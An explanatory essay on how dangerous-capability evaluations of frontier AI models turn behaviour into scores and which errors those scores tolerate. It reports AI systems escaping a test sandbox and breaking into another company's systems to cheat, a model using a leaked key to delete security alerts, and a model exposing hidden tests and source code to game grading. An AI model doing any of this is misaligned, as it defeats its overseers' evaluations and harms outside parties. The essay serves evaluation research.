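# How dangerous-capability evaluations turn a model's behaviour into scores, and which errors in those scores are tolerable

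## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what is it for?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of the models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The harms that get the most attention are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research automated to the point that people can no longer supervise it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run the tests before they release a model, and often during its training too. They reduce the results to a score, which can be a number or a level such as "High", and compare it with a threshold they set beforehand. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add stronger protections before releasing it, or keep it in-house.

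The threshold for "severe" harm differs even between two OpenAI documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rulebook, sets it at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets it at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

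The idea took its present shape in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper observed that training gives models skills that their developers neither intended nor foresaw. Developers already tested for bias, toxicity and untruthfulness, but hardly anyone tested for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives. The paper listed nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, political strategy and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and support itself financially). As a rule of thumb, it proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals of its own.

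Nine capabilities were too many to police, and by 2025 OpenAI tracked three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability must meet five conditions to be tracked, one of which is that it can be measured. Others that worry the company, such as long-range autonomy, go onto a second list for further research. The dangers OpenAI tracks therefore depend partly on what tests can measure.

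### Capability, tendency and safeguards

What a model can do is separate from what it tends to do. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno points out that an obedient model may help a malicious user do harm, while a disobedient one may break rules only because it is trying to be useful. Tests of what a model tends to do, called alignment or propensity evaluations, are harder to build than capability evaluations. An evaluator can show that a model is able to break into a server with one good performance, but showing that it never would requires assurance across every situation the model might meet. As Shevlane and colleagues noted, a chatbot's statement that it does not mind being switched off is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it.

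A test designed to measure capability can also produce evidence about a model's tendencies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

Safeguard tests check whether an attacker can get past the measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. These measures are the model's training to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous requests, restricted access, and security for the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model). *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry's own description of capability testing, leaves both safeguard tests and alignment tests out of its scope. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include most of the large Western developers.

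*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous capability differently, as a model's ability to move an outside attacker along the path to misuse. The measurement therefore includes the model's resistance to pressure, along with its knowledge and the usefulness of what it writes once it gives in. This is sensible for someone who wants to know how risky a product is at the time of testing. For a developer deciding how strong the safeguards must be, however, it mixes the capability with the protection against it. A model that knows how to culture a pathogen but refuses to explain it still has the capability. If an evaluator leaves refusals switched on and marks each one as a failure, the model appears to lack the knowledge. Some developers therefore keep low-refusal versions of their models only for testing, reasoning that attackers can remove refusals with known tricks or a little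 extra training.

### The main formats

The cheapest format is the question set. Jin and colleagues gave twelve commercial models four-choice questions on chemistry and biology, then estimated each model's knowledge with item response theory. This method from educational testing weighs questions by how hard they proved to be and gives each estimate a margin of error. A question set shows what a model knows, but not whether it can use that knowledge.

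Agent tasks get closer to that. Evaluators give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it work step by step in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. In "capture the flag", the standard cyber example, evaluators hide a piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and finds the text. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, Phuong (2024) described three suites of these challenges and acknowledged that people had designed them mostly for entertainment and training. Many were easy, and none was hard enough to represent the level of capability that would justify drastic action.

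In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A virologist, for example, tries to get the model to help with a dangerous procedure and judges whether its answers would be useful. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, used manual red-teaming alongside its question sets and agent tasks in one of the outside reviews that appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

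An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they already have. The organisers split participants into two groups, give only one of them the model, and compare the results. Musheno cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether participants finished a multistage procedure.

The Frontier Model Forum groups assessments by the inference they support, so one group can include several of these formats. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one whose risk the developer has already judged. It relies mainly on question sets and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill, such as troubleshooting in a wet lab, whose absence experts believe currently stops people from causing the harm. It mixes question sets, red-teaming and sometimes trials, and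 takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation runs a large part of the harmful scenario with safe substitutes, either with novices or with the model acting alone. Weak models usually undergo only the relative capability assessment. Threat simulations are so expensive that the Forum doubts they are worth running for every release.

Dangerous-capability evaluations depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) and a computing budget to bring out a model's best performance. For its Deep Research product, OpenAI built custom scaffolds, software that lets a model work through a task in stages and use tools. Elicitation can raise scores as much as a new model does. Phuong reported that scores rose by 10 to 20 percent on most tests between two generations of Gemini, and that a few weeks of deliberate elicitation then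 added roughly another 30 percent.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker being considered, since a state agency can do more of it than a lone amateur. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and match it to the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Even the best elicitation before release gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later, because users keep finding better ways to get results from a model.

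### Thresholds and system cards

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each tracked category. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps people with only basic relevant training to make known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it carries out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a person. The framework requires safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical. If OpenAI has not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate at Critical, development has to stop. The thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,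 that the company had begun to revise the framework.

These thresholds are described in words, but a test produces numbers, so somebody has to decide which result counts as a sign that a model has reached one. For example, answering virology questions correctly is not the same as giving "meaningful help to a novice", however many the model gets right.

The public mostly learns the outcome from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. In the first system card under the 2025 framework, which covered o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI stated that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. Verdicts like this can be wrong in two ways.

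### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, and that the evaluation ends in one verdict or the other.

| | Verdict: has the capability | Verdict: lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth: has the capability** | True positive (correct alarm) | False negative (missed danger) |
| **Truth: lacks the capability** | False positive (false alarm) | True negative (correct all-clear) |

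As in medicine, "positive" means that what the test looks for is present. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, shown in the left-hand part of the upper row. Its specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears.

Nobody can fill in this table with confidence for real models, because the evaluation is there to find out which row a model belongs in. But the table does show a trade-off. If evaluators lower the score at which they raise the alarm, models in both rows move from the right-hand column to the left, so evaluators miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. A better test reduces both kinds of error, but with a given test, someone has to choose which kind to tolerate more of. The sensible choice depends on what the test is for, and developers and regulators want quite different things from the same results.

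In their 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues put early warning first among the uses of these evaluations. Before a large training run, a developer can test the smaller models that lead up to it, try to forecast what the large one will be able to do, and repeat the tests at intervals during training. A sufficiently worrying result is a reason to delay the run, pause it or settle for a weaker model. Phuong likewise described Google DeepMind's tests as meant to trigger some time before a capability becomes critical. Such tests are therefore designed to flag models that do not yet have the capability. Measured against the capability threshold, these results are false positives, and a developer can tolerate many of them if they lead only to more testing. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers may over-include models for further assessment, since missing a capability has worse consequences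 than running an unnecessary test. False positives are harder to tolerate if a positive result leads directly to safeguards, as Google DeepMind had committed to. Missing a danger defeats the purpose of an early-warning test, and Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that this can happen when a capability appears only at larger scale, because tests on the smaller models then give no warning.

A rule-out is a conclusion, drawn from test results, that a model is below a capability threshold. OpenAI reached one for o3 and o4-mini. Nearly all the risk comes from false negatives, because the developer acts on a rule-out by leaving safeguards off. Most rule-outs assume that a dangerous feat requires some simpler skill, so a model that lacks the skill cannot perform the feat. A model that has the skill may still be unable to perform the feat, since it may require much else. OpenAI says that some of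 its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The inference fails if the skill is not actually necessary. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails at thinking up new biological threats but could still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

People disagree about how far current rule-outs can be trusted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Developers still rule capabilities out, because they must do so to release a model without the heaviest safeguards. OpenAI presents its determinations as judgements on all the evidence, including test scores, and in doubtful cases treats a model as over the threshold because it could not show otherwise. That is a reasonable way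 to handle doubt, but a reader cannot tell from a label such as "High" alone whether OpenAI found the capability or merely failed to rule it out.

When an evaluation is meant to show that a capability *is* present, the error to avoid is the false positive. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had earlier said only that Astra might meet the threshold, and it gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations before committing itself, understandably, given what a Critical finding demands. How hard it is to avoid a false positive depends on the test's format. A working attack on a previously unknown flaw is close to proof by itself, whereas a high score on a multiple-choice test may mean that the answers were in the training data. Phuong wanted harder tests partly because toy challenges will not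 convince anyone outside the model's developer that it is time to act.

Comparing models requires less accurate scores than reaching a verdict on one. To tell which of two models is more dangerous, or whether a new one is worse than the last, an evaluator needs the scores to be in the right order, even if the scores themselves are too high or too low. Jin and colleagues used another language model to grade answers and checked its scores against those of three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the automatic judge scored the models' resistance to pressure 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and the harmfulness of their output 18.4 points higher. Anyone who took those scores at face value would think the models safer than they are on the first measure and more dangerous than they are on the second. The researchers therefore used the judge only for ranking. Its order matched the experts'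 better for resistance, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement), than for harm, with a correlation of 0.63.

A comparison can tolerate less error when a developer uses it to rule out a dangerous capability. In the Forum's relative assessments, the developer concludes that a new model is safe because it scores below a model already considered safe. If the verdict on the older model was a false negative, every decision to clear a weaker model by comparison with it relies on the same mistake.

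Some developers want to use test results as a premise in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new requirements. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires providers to determine whether each risk is acceptable and to run state-of-the-art evaluations aimed at it, such as benchmarks, red-teaming or uplift studies, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A safety case can rest on inability (the model could not do it) or on safeguards (it could, but the protections will hold). An argument from inability is a rule-out with more steps, and one false negative defeats it. An argument from safeguards can still hold if the model is more capable than the developer thought, as long as the safeguards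 are strong enough for its actual capabilities.

Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming argues that a model lacks the ability to covertly pursue its own goals. The company cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reported that the model had not reached an alert threshold, a test score set below the capability threshold as a buffer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was a piece of research. Its role affects which errors are tolerable, because missing a danger would be an embarrassing but correctable mistake in a research paper, whereas in a release decision it would expose the public to that danger.

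Shevlane and colleagues hoped that evaluations would also keep the public and other outsiders informed, through incident reports to other developers and regulators, risk assessments open to comment, scientific papers, and demonstrations for people who don't read the papers. These audiences cannot run the follow-up test that would catch a false alarm or reread the transcripts that might expose a missed danger, so both errors are serious. The 2023 paper also warned that people may trust the results too much, and that developers may then release risky models with a false sense of security. Musheno proposes that evaluators disclose the limits of a result along with the score. A wrong verdict does less damage when readers know how often such verdicts are wrong, but system cards seldom include that figure.

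### From behaviour to decision

All of these uses rely on the same steps. In a cyber evaluation with a hundred challenges, for example, the model types commands, and the transcripts of those commands are the behaviour. A grader marks each challenge as solved or unsolved, and the share solved is the score. Evaluators compare the score with a level they chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI then adds evidence from red-teaming, outside experts and more expensive third-party tests before reaching a verdict.

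People other than the evaluators decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal specialists makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of separation so that launch dates don't put pressure on the evaluators, and so that an identifiable person takes responsibility for the remaining risk. The decision-makers consider more than scores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies and governments "partially rely" on these evaluations when they decide about releases. A model may go through this process several times, since OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

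A mistake at the start of the chain is hard to detect at the end. Suppose a tool in the sandbox failed to start in forty of the hundred challenges. The grader records forty failures, the share solved falls below the chosen level, and the advisory group reads that the model is below High. Every later step worked correctly, so unless somebody has read the transcripts, the leadership will approve the release based on a score that the broken tool lowered.

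## How does a model's behaviour become a single score?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to trace one task from the commands the model typed to that decision. People made a choice at every step in between, and most of those choices could reasonably have been different.

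### From a transcript to a pass or a fail

EDR Evasion is a task in the Cyber Range, OpenAI's collection of simulated company networks. The model has to break into a network service, move to a second machine, read the network's detection rules, and use them to avoid the defences until it has collected a hidden flag. In its first attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex gained the access it needed but set off so many alerts that the system withheld the flag. It kept searching the machine and found a key that OpenAI had accidentally exposed in a log. It used the key to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them, and took the flag.

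OpenAI then had to decide whether this counted as a pass. The model had the flag, and a real intruder would also use a leaked key. OpenAI itself called the trick realistic. But OpenAI had built the scenario to test whether a model can avoid detection, and the leaked key was a flaw in the test infrastructure. OpenAI fixed the flaw and ran the scenario again. The model tried similar tricks and failed, so the published table lists the scenario as a fail. In another scenario, HTTPS Oracle, the model had also taken a shortcut through a logging service. After OpenAI fixed that problem, the model found the intended vulnerability, so the scenario is listed as a pass.

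Graders also need a rule for models that decline to answer. On one set of OpenAI's biology questions, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30 percent of the time, which lowered its score in the published chart. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts those answers as successes so that refusals don't hide knowledge. The same transcripts therefore get a higher score for the decision than for the chart. OpenAI accepts some false positives by doing this, since a model may refuse a question it could not have answered.

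### From attempts to a success rate

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run it several times. If it succeeds s times in n attempts, its mean success rate is

p = s / n

which is only a rough estimate when n is small. Evaluators can also work out the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

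chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt (p = 0.1), its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (k = 10) is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. An evaluator can truthfully report either figure. Researchers call the 10 percent figure pass@1 and the 65 percent figure pass@10.

The k-attempt figure may be the right one for questions about misuse, because an attacker who can rerun the program freely needs to break in only once. For reliability, the mean is the right figure, because a person who hands work to an agent without checking it cares how often the work comes back wrong. But the k-attempt figure suits misuse only if the attacker can tolerate the failures and recognise the success. A hacker knows whether he has got in, but a novice with ten different protocols for growing a virus, one of them correct,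 may have no way to tell which one it is.

OpenAI used both measures. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds. By the formula above, a model that succeeds on about 4 percent of attempts has an even chance of passing. On CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, OpenAI scored single attempts, using three runs. It reasoned that an attacker whose tool works consistently spends less and is harder to catch, since some defences look for attacks repeated on a large scale.

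Both measures treat an attempt that nearly worked like one that never got started. Milestones give partial credit. The evaluator divides the task into steps and reports the share completed, or a weighted share:

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where x is 1 for a step the model completed and 0 for one it did not, and w is the weight of that step. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suitable case, a simulated intrusion into a company network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, divides into 32 steps. A model that stops after step 24 scores 0 on a pass-or-fail basis and 0.75 with equal weights. At the time of that report no model had completed the institute's other simulation, of an industrial control system, so pass-or-fail marking gave every model the same zero, while milestones might have separated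 them. The drawback is that somebody has to set the weights. Equal weights give a routine network scan as much credit as the hardest break-in, and a model can score 0.75 while remaining stuck at a step that no attacker could skip.

### From tasks to an average

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, which OpenAI reported as 80 percent. If OpenAI had counted the use of the leaked key in EDR Evasion as a pass, the score would have been 13 of 15, or 87 percent.

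The choice of denominator can matter more than that. OpenAI gave an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, a pass rate of 47 percent on the same range. That is seven passes out of fifteen scenarios, but the table has a dash instead of a result for four of the fifteen. Counting only the eleven scenarios with results, the pass rate would be 64 percent. The set of tasks also changes. OpenAI added new scenarios for this release, ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because of technical trouble, and had stopped reporting its easier capture-the-flag challenges as models improved.

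An average also doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, the newer model averages 59 percent on ten long attack scenarios and succeeds at least once on nine of them. A model that always solved six of the scenarios and never solved the other four would have almost the same average. A defender would want to know which of these two models he was facing.

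In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) describe a score as the output of five steps: assembling the questions, writing the prompt, running the model, extracting and marking the answer, and averaging. They audited eight public cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions, on ten models and found faults at every step.

On one multiple-choice benchmark, Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent when it wrote out an answer and a program searched the text for the chosen letter. It scored 86.6 percent when the researchers skipped the written answer and checked which letter the model rated most probable. The reverse was true of Qwen3.6, which scored 85.9 percent with written answers and 59.2 percent with probabilities. No single correction would therefore fix both models' scores, and Berriche and colleagues do not consider either method better in general.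 For some models, evaluators can only use written answers, because the services through which they accessed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do not provide the probabilities.

On a task that asks for the underlying weakness behind a software flaw, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers in 1,000, both correct. The benchmark's program ignores unreadable answers, so it reported a score of 100 percent. Counting unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2 percent. Another benchmark limited GPT-5.4's answers to five tokens (fragments of words), but the server rejected any limit below sixteen, so every request returned an error message. The grader searched those messages for the letters A to D and marked a few of them correct, which gave the model a score of 0.3 percent. With a limit of sixteen tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent.

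These are the extremes. Across the eight models that allowed the comparison, the median gap between written answers and probabilities was 2.8 percentage points. The benchmarks also test knowledge and analysis, and OpenAI did not use any of them for its verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex. Still, when the researchers standardised the procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Many of the faults lowered scores, which could produce false negatives in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Somebody will probably investigate a score as absurd as 0.3 percent for a leading model, but an evaluator could easily accept 45.7 percent because it looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model.

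### A full example: METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which means little to anyone who doesn't know the questions. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, converts its results into hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

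To calculate a score, METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher usually estimates one. In January, METR (2026) released a new version of its suite with 228 tasks. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer.

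The model then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt is a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, assuming that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. For each model, a program finds the h and β that make the curve match the observed successes as closely as possible. Similar tasks come in families, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which stops a large family from dominating the result.

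When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls with length, and it is needed to calculate the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, both from the same attempts and the same curve.

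A twelve-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. In January, METR (2026) set out to correct the misreading that the model can work alone for twelve hours. Near its horizon, a model can have a much better than even chance on some tasks and a much worse one on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

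The fitted curve can also turn better results into a lower score. In March, METR (2026) took the real results of Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Strong models sometimes fail trivial tasks, and the fitting program can account for those failures only by making the whole curve flatter, so that it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter one.

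A mistake in METR's program had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the program subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve a little flatter than the data warranted. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, even though the models and their transcripts had not changed.

Other defensible choices change the result more. METR has published some of its tasks, and using only the private ones cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Correcting for errors in the human times might take off another 25 to 40 percent, though METR is very unsure of that figure. All these results fall within METR's interval for the model, which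 runs from roughly 5 to 61 hours.

METR believes that task selection matters more than any of its modelling choices. When it changed its task suite in January, the horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Horizons are good for showing large improvements between models, since the best ones went from minutes to hours in about three years. They are much less useful for deciding whether a particular model exceeds a threshold of, say, ten hours.

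### How to count cheating

In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case, code that the model hid in its intermediate submissions revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

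METR looks for such attempts with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers. What to do with them afterwards is a separate decision, and METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
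| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each row depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody tested. Counting them as successes treats stealing the answer as equivalent to solving the task. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends past a year. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

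METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, although the time horizon then contributed little to the decision it was supposed to inform. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post before publication, but it reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

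The standard rule gives the lowest score, so in a dangerous-capability evaluation it is the rule most likely to produce a false negative. Under this rule, a successful theft of hidden source code also scores zero, though someone assessing cyber risk might count the theft as evidence of skill. OpenAI avoided this problem in EDR Evasion by fixing the loophole and running the task again, which showed what the model does without the shortcut. But this approach takes time and works only for loopholes that somebody has noticed.

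### From results to a level

Evaluators still have to convert their percentages into levels such as "High". Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets out one method. The evaluator groups tasks by difficulty, calculates the model's success rate in each group and plots the rates as a curve, which normally starts near 100 percent and falls towards zero as the tasks get harder. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate in advance, such as 10 percent. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that threshold.

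Suppose a model succeeds on 98, 80, 45, 12 and 2 percent of attempts at difficulties one to five. The highest difficulty it can handle is four if the cut-off is 10 percent, but only two if the cut-off is 50 percent. A low cut-off suits misuse, since a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will probably succeed at least once in ten tries. Irregular acknowledges that the method loses detail, but argues that decision-makers often need one number.

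METR's time horizon works the same way, with human hours as the scale of difficulty and a 50 percent success rate as the cut-off. If METR used 10 percent instead, the curve for Opus 4.6 would give a horizon of nearly 500 hours. That figure is not credible, because METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. A low cut-off is the natural choice for evaluating misuse, but it requires tasks that the model almost always fails, and evaluators are running short of those.

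In Irregular's scheme, capability levels amount to a risk only in certain combinations. An attacker can carry out a given threat with any of several sets of skills, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one set. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails has little bearing on the threat of an autonomous attack on a large company's network. The risk is much greater if the model also has even basic skill at breaking into machines and moving between them.

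OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.3-Codex was simpler. The company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a passing score. A model must pass all three before OpenAI considers it a candidate for High, though OpenAI regards passing as "necessary but not sufficient".

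Under such a rule, a small difference on one benchmark can put two models at different levels. OpenAI wrote that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency that High requires. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark OpenAI assigned to consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90, a gap of about three attempts out of roughly a hundred. The gap on the Cyber Range was much wider, at 53 against 80 percent, and OpenAI's leadership also considered other evidence. Some of that evidence weighed against a High rating. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on the kind of long attack scenarios on which Astra later averaged 59 percent, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them.

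In the last step, the developer describes the level in words. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI wrote that the model "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". For GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but could not rule it out and was taking precautions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out that doubt when he announced the model on X, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune then wrote that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to enable real-world harm.

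## What does a single score leave out?

Altman's announcement left out the uncertainty in OpenAI's verdict, but evaluators had already discarded far more information. At each step from transcript to percentage, they treat different behaviours as the same. A model that solves four tasks out of ten scores 40 percent, whichever of the 210 possible sets of four it solves.

Leaving out which tasks a model solved often does no harm. If the ten tasks are interchangeable, nobody needs to know which four it solved. The omission matters for a decision only if models with the same score should be handled differently.

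### When the loss matters

Suppose a developer tests two models on ten tasks taken from the steps of an attack on a company network. Suppose also that attackers can already manage most of the steps with free tools, but are stopped because they can't write a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Step | Tasks | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
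| Scanning the network | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Writing deceptive emails | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing a working exploit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Moving to other machines | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 (40%) | 4 (40%) |

Model A helps with work that attackers can already do, so the developer could release it with ordinary safeguards. Model B supplies the missing step and needs much stronger safeguards. No cut-off on the total can produce both decisions. If the developer sets the cut-off at 30 percent, model A is a false positive, and if it sets the cut-off at 50 percent, model B is a false negative. The total may still be good enough if the developer only wants to choose models for closer testing. If it picks every model above 30 percent, it loses nothing by ignoring the rows of the table.

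Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this into a formal condition. Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark records about a candidate s, and let D(s) be the right action for that candidate. The benchmark is complete for the decision if there is some rule φ such that

D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate s

Someone who sees only the evidence can always choose the right action if and only if all candidates with the same evidence call for the same action. Mansouri and Arai call a group of candidates with the same evidence a fibre, and call it mixed if its members need different actions. Models A and B are in a mixed fibre if the evidence is the total score. A more accurate benchmark doesn't necessarily help. In the hardest setting of one of their simulations, a benchmark with no measurement error settled the decision for only 45.4 percent of candidates.

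A developer also cannot recover the information the total discarded by processing the score further. Under the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data. If the developer converts 40 percent into a level or a rank, the result depends only on the 40 percent, so it will be the same for models A and B.

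Evaluators can correct a score later if they have kept the model's text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed the program that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on a set of maths problems went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, although the text was the same. Singh needed the saved text to make this correction, because nobody could have worked out the second figure from the first.

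Mansouri and Arai tested their condition on materials screening, which is unrelated to AI risk. The benchmark evidence was each material's predicted formation energy, the energy change when the material forms from its elements. The right decision depended on a different property, whether the material's band gap (which affects how it conducts electricity) was above a set value. Acting on the benchmark alone meant doing whatever was right for most materials with similar predictions, and this gave the wrong decision for 20.3 percent of candidates. Mansouri and Arai then tried a more cautious rule, acting on the benchmark only if the same action was right for every known material with a similar prediction, and otherwise looking up the band gap. This reduced wrong decisions to 0.128 percent.

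The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the cautious rule settled only 2.46 percent of candidates from the benchmark and sent the rest for measurement. A measured band gap is more reliable than a guess. The 2.46 percent is more informative than the improvement, since it shows how little the benchmark had settled. Even so, measuring nearly everything was the cheaper policy as long as one measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

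A second test, on toxic chemicals, shows that the formal condition can be too strict. Mansouri and Arai used the results of seven laboratory assays as evidence for a decision that depended on an eighth. They classed 97.9 percent of cases as mixed, yet following the majority was wrong for only 1.19 percent of compounds, because most of the mixed groups contained very few exceptions. They therefore also give a version of the condition that accounts for how serious each wrong decision is. A 1 percent error rate may be acceptable in a first screening of chemicals but unacceptable when each error is a missed weapon.

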